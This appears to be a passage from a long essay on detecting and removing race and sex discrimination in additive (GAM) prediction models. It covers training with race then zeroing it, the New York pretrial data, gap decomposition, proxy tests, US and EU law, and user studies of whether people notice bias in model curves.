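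With more inputs, the share of the direct effect that returns through them equals the share of the variation in $r$ that a linear fit on those inputs explains. That share is 20% in this example, but it can be much higher. In the study of recommendation letters, a language model identified the applicant's sex from the unaltered text 99.9% of the time. Leaving out a separate field for sex would have almost no effect on a tool that reads such letters.

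### Training with race and removing it afterwards

Agarwal and colleagues advise developers to keep race in the model during training, look at its curve, and then set the curve to zero. They argue that nobody can see a race effect in a model that has no race curve, and that if developers drop race before training, its effect is likely to spread to correlated inputs, where it is harder to remove. Both reasons are sound. In the example, their method removes the direct effect of 0.5 and also keeps the extra 0.1 out of the weight on $x$.

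However, the method leaves the gap of 1.0 that comes through $x$. If heavier policing gave group B longer criminal records, adjusting the race curve cannot remove that bias from the predictions.

The method also reduces accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues expect the AUC to fall, since race helps to predict the outcome, but do not report by how much. In the example, zeroing the curve lowers accuracy more than leaving $r$ out from the start (0.0625 against 0.050). This always happens on the training records when the two weights differ, because 1.1 is by definition the most accurate weight for a model that has only $x$. When Chang and colleagues left race out of their Broward model, its loss rose by 0.1%, so zeroing the race curve there would probably also reduce accuracy only slightly.

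After the developer zeroes the centred curve, predictions at every value of $x$ are 0.25 too low for group B and 0.25 too high for group A, measured against the recorded outcomes. This shift is a correction if biased records created the direct effect. If the groups really do behave differently, the shift is an error that gives members of group A higher scores than their behaviour justifies. The curve looks the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell which one applies.

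Removing the race curve can go wrong in three ways. Agarwal and colleagues centre each curve so that zeroing it will not bias the predictions, but in a yes-or-no model centring preserves only the average log-odds. With a constant of −2 and steps of +1 and −1 for two equal-sized groups, zeroing the curve would lower the average predicted risk from 15.8% to 11.9%. A gap of 0.49, like the unadjusted one in Broward, would cause a negligible shift, and a developer can always refit the constant. If the model has pair terms that include race, the developer must remove those too. And if training stopped while the race curve was still flat, as in the "best first" example, zeroing it changes nothing, because the effect is already in the other inputs.

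Leaving race out is least effective when the other inputs almost determine it, but training with race is also least reliable then. If the other inputs explain 90% of the variation in $r$, the margin of error on its weight is about three times as wide as it would be if they were unrelated to $r$.

### A test on New York defendants

The idea predates neural additive models. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed eliminating proxy effects in a way that loses less accuracy than banning contentious inputs such as postcodes. Yang and Dobbie (2020) applied this method to pretrial release in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. They train a linear model with race as an input, then give every defendant the average value for race when calculating scores. This has the same effect as zeroing a centred race curve.

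The data covered 264,379 Black and white men, 76% of them Black, whom New York City had charged between 2008 and 2013 and released before trial. The models predicted who would miss a court date. The table shows the results of a simulation that releases the half of these men with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Missed court among those released |
|---|---|---|
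| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Trained with race, then everyone given the average | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Leaving race out raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and the more careful removal added only another 0.9 points. Yang and Dobbie estimate that the extra step would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants across the city during those years, with only 76 more missed court appearances. Because the simulation fixes the total number of releases, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released. The simulation includes only men whom judges had released, so the results might differ for those who stayed in jail.

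The model in the last row of the table is for cases where the records of Black defendants are suspect. It uses only white defendants to learn how each input relates to missed court dates, then applies those weights to everybody. If police or courts treat Black defendants differently, their outcomes can no longer distort the weights, but the model still treats each man's criminal record as accurate. Some weights change a lot. Ten more years of age lowers the predicted risk by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 in the model that uses race.

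Yang and Dobbie call the predictions from both of their methods "race neutral". I think that goes too far, because they acknowledge that biased policing can affect criminal records, and their methods leave those records as they are. In their made-up example, 80% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a prior record. After the adjustment, the average predicted risk is still 64% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants, compared with 67% and 32% when race is left out, and 80% and 20% when race is used.

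A stricter rule would exclude race and every input correlated with it. In the New York data, this would have left no inputs, because all eleven of the others were correlated with race. With so many defendants, even a trivial correlation would have been detectable, so the finding mainly shows that excluding every correlated input is unworkable.

### Splitting a gap between groups

An additive model allows an exact account of where a difference in scores comes from, even if race and sex are not inputs. Each person's score is a sum, so the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps in their average contributions:

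$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar{f}_{k,A} - \bar{f}_{k,B}\right)$$

The bars stand for group averages. The constant cancels out, and where the curves are centred makes no difference. Any pair terms add more items to the sum. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the split is exact in log-odds but not in probabilities.

Yang and Dobbie published enough figures to do this for New York. Multiplying the weights in their full model by the differences between the groups' averages gives a predicted gap of about 5.6 percentage points, close to the recorded one (16% of Black and 10% of white defendants missed court). Race contributes 3.5 points, earlier missed court dates 2.5, and everything else combined −0.4. With the weights from the model that leaves race out, the gap is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.1 after the more careful removal. So leaving race out shifted only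 around 0.3 of its 3.5 points to the other inputs.

The split is even more useful for text. For example, a hypothetical résumé model could add up a weight for each term to get the log-odds of an interview.

| Term | Weight | Men who use it | Women who use it | Contribution to the gap in men's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | −0.8 | 0% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Each of ten verbs | +0.3 | 40% | 20% | 0.06 |
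| All ten verbs together | | | | 0.60 |
| A relevant degree | +1.0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Anyone checking this model for sex discrimination would immediately notice the word "women's", which cuts the odds of an interview by more than half for every woman who uses it. But only 10% of the women use it, so it accounts for just 0.08 of the total gap of 0.68. Deleting it would leave a gap of 0.60, enough to turn a 10% chance of an interview into about 17%.

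Each verb looks harmless on its own, because a weight of +0.3 is modest and "executed" has no obvious connection with sex. A reader going through 50,000 terms sorted by weight might never reach the verbs. Sorting the terms by their contribution to the gap would put all ten verbs just below "women's" and move the degree, which has the largest weight, to the bottom.

A small total gap would not show that the model is fair to women, because a term that favours women could cancel the whole 0.68 and leave the penalty on "women's" in place. An auditor therefore needs both lists, one to find severe penalties that affect few people and one to find mild advantages that add up.

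If Amazon's models added up a weight for each term, someone inspecting the weights would probably have noticed the penalty on "women's" and, if they recognised the names, the penalties on the two women's colleges. They would probably have missed most of the verbs that raised scores, so removing only the terms the team had noticed could easily have left most of the gap between men's and women's scores.

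Amazon was well placed to do better, because it had the résumés and could have guessed most applicants' sex from their first names. Comparing men's and women's average scores in each of the 500 models would have shown which models' score gaps to break down by term, without anyone having to read 25 million weights. The breakdown would not have settled which terms were legitimate. If men more often listed a programming language that the job required, that language would appear in the list alongside the verbs.

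### When a black box switches to proxies

For models that are not additive, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, split the gap between the groups' average predictions using Shapley values. This method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the gap is the winnings. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the gap changes when each one is added. The shares always add up to the whole gap. For an additive model, in log-odds, they are the same as in the simple split above.

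A 2020 experiment shows why a missing sex effect proves little about a model's fairness. The researchers trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for relying on sex. The new model did not respond to sex at all, so its curve for sex would have been flat. But its predictions matched the old model's for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The new model relied more on marital status and relationship instead. Since "relationship" can take the value "husband", the model had hardly lost any information about sex.

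Another model, trained with a penalty on the gap itself, showed the opposite pattern. Its predictions were roughly equal for men and women because it used sex and relationship to offset the effects of marital status and other inputs. A visible sex effect can therefore keep two groups' average scores equal, although a lawyer might object to that effect more than to the original gap.

Begley and colleagues also found, using the Broward records, that narrowing the gap in predictions between racial groups from 10 percentage points to half a point lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Narrowing the gap this way removes much more than zeroing a race curve does, because it also suppresses differences that come through criminal records.

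### Measuring how much an input reveals

Some measures show how closely an input is tied to race or sex before a model is trained. Correlation is the obvious choice, but it can miss a revealing value that few people have. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, November 2026) proposes looking at the input's most revealing value instead, and calls this the input's proxy capacity.

The test works on one input and one group at a time:

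1. Divide the input into regions, such as tenths of the age distribution or the separate values of a category.
2. In each region, calculate the share of people who belong to the group.
3. Take the highest share, and flag the input if it reaches a threshold $T$.

A single threshold for all groups would be unfair to small ones. If a group makes up half the population, a region that is 95% group members has 19 times the odds of membership found in the population as a whole. For a group that makes up 3%, reaching 95% would take evidence about 614 times as strong as none at all. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, $B$, which is how many times more common the region is inside the group than outside it. If the group's share of the population is $\pi$, the threshold is

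$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With $B = 19$, this gives 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one.

In one of Sharma's artificial datasets, only 1% of people had a certain value of one input. Of those people, 74% belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, but the correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.16. On the census records that Begley and colleagues also used, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It would have warned a developer about one of the two inputs that took over when sex was suppressed.

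The user chooses $B$, and no regulator has said which value is right. The choice can change the test's result. In California census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 11.7% of everyone. With $B = 3$ the threshold is 28%, so the test flags schooling. With $B = 19$, 29% would be far below the threshold.

Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single inputs and can miss a set of inputs that jointly reveal the group, as the verbs do in the constructed résumé model. Men are only twice as likely as women to use each verb, so no verb would be flagged even with $B = 3$. But if equal numbers of men and women apply and people choose the verbs independently, about 96% of the applicants who use six or more of the ten verbs would be men. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression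 Models*, look instead for parts of a model's calculation that correlate closely with the protected attribute. This method suits the verbs better, because each verb has a correlation of only 0.22 with sex, but their combined contribution has a correlation of 0.58.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses the omitted-variable formula to test insurers' prices. The test fits the prices with and without race and checks whether the weight on another input changes, as the weight on $x$ changed from 1.0 to 1.1. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that change treats the two fits as independent, although both use the same prices, and so overstates it. On quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual formula flagged none. With Huang and Hooker's corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it was also large enough to count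 as a violation under their rule. They present these results as an illustration because the data describe postcodes rather than customers and rely on estimates of race. Passing the test also provides only limited reassurance, because in the example with $x$ and $r$ it measures only the change of 0.1, not the other 1.0.

### Changing a proxy instead of dropping it

Deleting a proxy may lose useful information. Sharma trains a second model that adds a correction to each person's value so that no region reveals too much about the group. In the California data, the correction cut the highest share from 29% to about 16% and kept roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that schooling had added.

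I doubt that this makes a model fundamentally less discriminatory. The correction is calculated from the person's other inputs, which the final model also uses, so a flexible enough model could reconstruct the correction and reverse it to recover the original value. The method also ruins shape inspection, because the contribution of "adjusted schooling" depends on every input that went into the correction. The paper discloses that Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that paid for the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

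In *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) take a simpler approach that suits additive models better. They merge neighbouring ranges of an input when the boundary between them predicts group membership better than it predicts the outcome. A curve for schooling might then have one step for everybody without a diploma instead of several. The prediction is cruder, but anyone can still read the curve, and it no longer distinguishes between the merged ranges.

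### The law on using race and sex to check for bias

Nearly all of these methods require data on people's race or sex, at least for a sample. In the United States, the legal risk depends mainly on when the developer uses that data.

Using race or sex to score individuals carries the most legal risk. When a government body treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a policy narrowly tailored to it. Different treatment by sex requires what the Supreme Court calls an "exceedingly persuasive justification". Yang and Dobbie found that every commonly used tool in criminal justice left race out, although some included sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. A hiring tool that, like the equalised census model, kept a sex step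 to balance its other inputs would be very hard to defend.

The law is less clear on whether a developer may use race in training but not in scoring. Yang and Dobbie argue that this should be constitutional because two defendants who differ only in race get the same score, and that leaving race out of training serves equal treatment less well. In 2020 they could still cite university admissions as an area where the Supreme Court had allowed some use of race. Their argument has probably been harder to win since 2023, when the Court struck down race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. That ruling doesn't settle whether race may be used in training, because it concerned decisions about individual applicants rather than the weights in a formula. As of November 2026, Sharma still says the legality of using demographic data during model development is not definitively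 established.

Measuring a finished tool's results by race and sex is legally safer. New York City's audit law requires it for hiring tools, and according to Huang and Hooker, Colorado and New York State now make insurers show that their pricing does not discriminate. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, still lets applicants sue over disparate impact, as the Workday plaintiffs have done.

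Data on protected traits are often missing, as applicants' ages were in the Workday case. Lenders commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses, which makes the results less accurate. In an example from Sharma, the estimates give members of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% chance, so a region that is 95% group members appears to be 86%.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest that lawmakers could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, or to use models that isolate the predictive power of inputs that are not suspect. The second option resembles training with race and then removing it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes legal caps on how strongly an input may act as a proxy, which courts and developers would refine over time. It would leave plaintiffs to show that a less discriminatory algorithm exists, provided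 they can get data to test one, because the burden would be almost impossible to meet without it.

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, treats racial and ethnic origin as a special category of data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex is not a special category. A European employer therefore needs an ordinary legal basis to compare a tool's scores for men and women, but must meet much stricter conditions to compare scores for ethnic groups.

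The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds an exception that lets the provider of a high-risk system process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include recruitment tools and many of the tools police use to assess the risk of reoffending. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

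This would let the developer of a hiring tool measure how much each input contributes to an ethnic gap in scores, but it gives no such right to an outside researcher or to the employer that uses the tool. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class. In the same package, it proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, originally due to apply from August 2026.

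## Whether people notice discrimination in the curves

People can find discrimination in a curve only if they look at it and understand it. Experiments on how people read plots of models have had mostly discouraging results. The main experiments with additive curves tested whether people noticed faults unrelated to race or sex, and the most detailed experiments on race and sex used other kinds of displays.

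### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six of them had an additive model with its curves, and the other five had a black box with SHAP plots, which show how much each input raised or lowered individual predictions.

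The records and the questions contained six problems that data scientists encounter in their everyday work. For example, the researchers set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age, as a programmer might do when ages are missing. This made predicted income spike at 38.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
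| Education recorded as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Model too old for current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

Most participants noticed the last two problems, but the questions made those easy to spot. One asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and the other asked for improvements based on only 20 wrong predictions. The other four problems were faults in the data. Participants noticed one of these four on average, even though each question named the affected input and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

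Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who was shown additive curves noticed the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it about as ready to use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness favourably.

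People read the additive plots more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP plots. But only 2% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured on plots of a single input, and almost half got it wrong. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. Someone who made that mistake with a race curve might read a step of +0.10 as a 10% risk.

One participant with SHAP plots wrote that the model did not seem "very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias", since its top inputs looked reasonable. That is a poor test for bias, because Begley and colleagues had found in the same census records that marital status and relationship could almost entirely replace sex as inputs. Another participant made a much better start to an audit by noticing that marital status was the top input and asking whether lenders should then favour married people.

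People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to use the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of 818 people, most of them beginners or complete novices, also reports that people who better understood the plots of biased models trusted those models less. Extra information can also create undeserved trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), some of the 83 participants saw accuracy statistics, which do not show whether a model uses race or sex, alongside an explanation of the model. The study concludes that such additions raised support for models that discriminated.

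### Enough information, but missed anyway

People may miss a fault because the plot lacks the necessary information or because they don't recognise what they see. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, separated these two causes when the fault was missing ages. They trained a program to detect from the numbers behind each display whether a set of records had the fault. They then asked 80 online workers the same question, 20 for each display, after practice on 15 examples with feedback.

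| Display | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the answers right. The additive model's contributions contained everything needed to find the fault, yet people got about a third of the answers wrong, even after practising on exactly this fault. An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which fault to look for. However, these workers were not data scientists, and they saw scatter plots of contributions instead of finished curves. The small difference between SHAP and the additive model could easily be due to chance.

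For the scores in the table, the program was given 1,000 people's contributions at once. Its accuracy on the additive model was still 100% with 100 people, but fell to 88% with ten and 65% with one. A rejected applicant who receives only their own contributions would therefore have little chance of finding this kind of fault.

One person's contributions can be uninformative even for simpler questions. Chen and colleagues asked another group of workers whether increasing an input would raise a person's prediction. Those who saw the additive model's contributions for that person were right 46% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw no explanation. A positive contribution does not show whether the curve is rising or falling at that point. Likewise, a defendant who sees "race: −0.12" cannot tell how someone of another race would have scored unless the contributions for other races are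 also shown.

### The effort of reading a jagged curve

Additive models can also produce curves that are tiring to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 lay people rate the mental effort that 144 additive curves required, from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks})$$

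The formula predicts a rating of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. It explained 86% of the variation in the curves' average ratings.

These participants were probably better than most people at reading graphs. The researchers recruited 83 people and excluded the 26 who got any of the five questions on a line-graph test wrong. They also removed the labels from the curves, so nobody had to work out what a curve meant for a loan or a prison sentence. All the inputs were numerical, so the result is relevant to curves for age or prior arrests but not to the graphs for race or sex, which have only a few steps.

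Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers could use the formula to choose model settings that keep accuracy high and make the curves easier to read. Those settings could also hide problems from an auditor. The spike at age 38 is a kink, so smoothing it away would make the age curve easier to read but remove the only visible sign of the missing ages.

### Bias shown openly and bias through a proxy

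In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice bias against women. They gave 350 lay people in the United States advice from a biased model and asked them to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

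The loans came from a real lending site, but the researchers invented the applicants' genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time. Each participant first judged five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay.

Most participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's score. The model was a logistic regression, which is additive, but the chart showed its contributions for one applicant at a time, not as curves. The table shows what changed when people had the chart.

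| Effect of the bar chart | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, out of 5 | −0.89 | No clear change |
| Share citing unfairness as a reason to disagree | +33 points | No clear change |
| Share of women judged likely to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men judged likely to repay | No clear change | No clear change |

The chart helped people notice the bias when gender was an explicit input, but not when the university acted as a proxy for it. In both cases the chart made their decisions less equal. People who could see the penalty for being a woman called the model less fair but still followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the bars may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Following the model also made participants slightly more accurate, because women in these records repaid less often.

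The comments show how a proxy can mislead. One participant wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had picked colleges with similar rankings. Someone at Amazon who saw low weights for two women's colleges and didn't recognise the names could have drawn the same conclusion.

After people had judged ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also got a separate chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Among people who had the bar chart, receiving both disclosures lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 and raised the share of women judged likely to repay by 10 percentage points. People without the bar chart also rated the model as less fair after both disclosures, but their decisions did not become significantly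 more equal.

This is weaker support for disclosure than it seems. People who had both the bar chart and the disclosure made decisions about as unequal as those of people who had neither, so the disclosure mainly undid the harm from the chart. The disclosure also always came before the second set of applicants, so practice could explain part of the change. Some people were unmoved by the disclosure, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

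### A chart of the bias itself

A different approach is to show people how biased the model is instead of leaving them to infer it from the inputs. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 lay people in the United States, half Black and half white. Their chart showed a model's total racial bias, with a bar for each input's share of it.

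Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles the researchers had built from the Broward records. The researchers balanced the profiles so that reoffending was equally common among Black and white people and among men and women. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with both advice and the chart. The researchers used no real model. They made the advice right half the time and set the bias in the charts with random numbers.

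For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between the denial rates for two groups, ignoring its direction. The table gives the averages in percentage points. The last row shows what the average gap would have been if participants had decided every case by tossing a coin.

| Gap in denial rates | Alone, 8 cases | Advice, 16 cases | Advice and chart, 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
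| Between Black and white people | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Between men and women | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Expected from coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

With eight cases, each participant saw only four Black and four white people. Someone with no racial preference could easily deny parole to three from one group and one from the other, which this measure counts as a gap of 50 percentage points. With more cases, such chance gaps tend to shrink. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation found no significant effect from the different numbers of cases, but deciding by coin toss would produce almost the whole decline. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the chart made decisions fairer. Testing that would require the same number of cases in each condition.

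Participants agreed with the advice 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly identified the amount of bias in 65% of answers and its direction in 60%. The chart lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

### Editing the curves by hand

Someone who notices a bad pattern in an additive model can change it directly. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduces a tool that lets a user select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or make it rise throughout. The model then uses the edited curve without retraining, and the other curves stay the same.

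The best-documented use is medical. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), a physician on the research team edited a model, trained on the records of 26,564 patients, that predicted which children should receive treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve showed a peak in risk at about 96°F that made no physiological sense, and a dip between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had delayed treatment in that range to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician removed the peak and the dip, worried that a very sick child with a temperature in the dip's range might go untreated.

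This is a success for reading curves, by an expert who knew the subject. The evidence for it is the physician's judgement, since the hospital had not yet adopted the edited model. The physician could use physiology to judge that the dip was wrong, but an employer who edits the curve for career breaks has no comparable standard and could choose whatever shape is convenient.

Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media, who found it easy to use. The study found that data scientists already commonly alter models to satisfy regulators, by changing the inputs or the training settings. When they edit a curve instead, people can at least see where the model was changed.

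But editing a curve can hide a problem without fixing it. In Kaur's census records, the spike at 38 came from high earners who were really other ages. If their true ages were distributed like those of other high earners, every other age was missing 10% of its high earners, and the model would put the odds of a high income there about 10% too low. Flattening the spike would make the curve look right but leave those odds too low.

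Edits can also affect groups that the editor wasn't thinking about. Wang and colleagues give the example of a change for elderly patients, which affects women more because they live longer. In hiring, the number of interviews may be fixed, so raising some applicants' scores means others lose interviews. The tool therefore recalculates accuracy for any subgroup the user selects and shows which other inputs are unusual among the people affected. It can reveal harm to women or a racial group only if the records include sex or race and the user thinks to look.

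Accuracy is measured against the records, so if their labels are prejudiced, an edit that corrects for the prejudice will tend to make the model appear less accurate. Retraining on the same records would also bring back the original pattern.

A company could use the tool to prepare for an audit by flattening the sex curve while leaving the differences that come through other inputs. The tool saves every edit with a time and a note, but an outside auditor can use that history only if the company hands it over.
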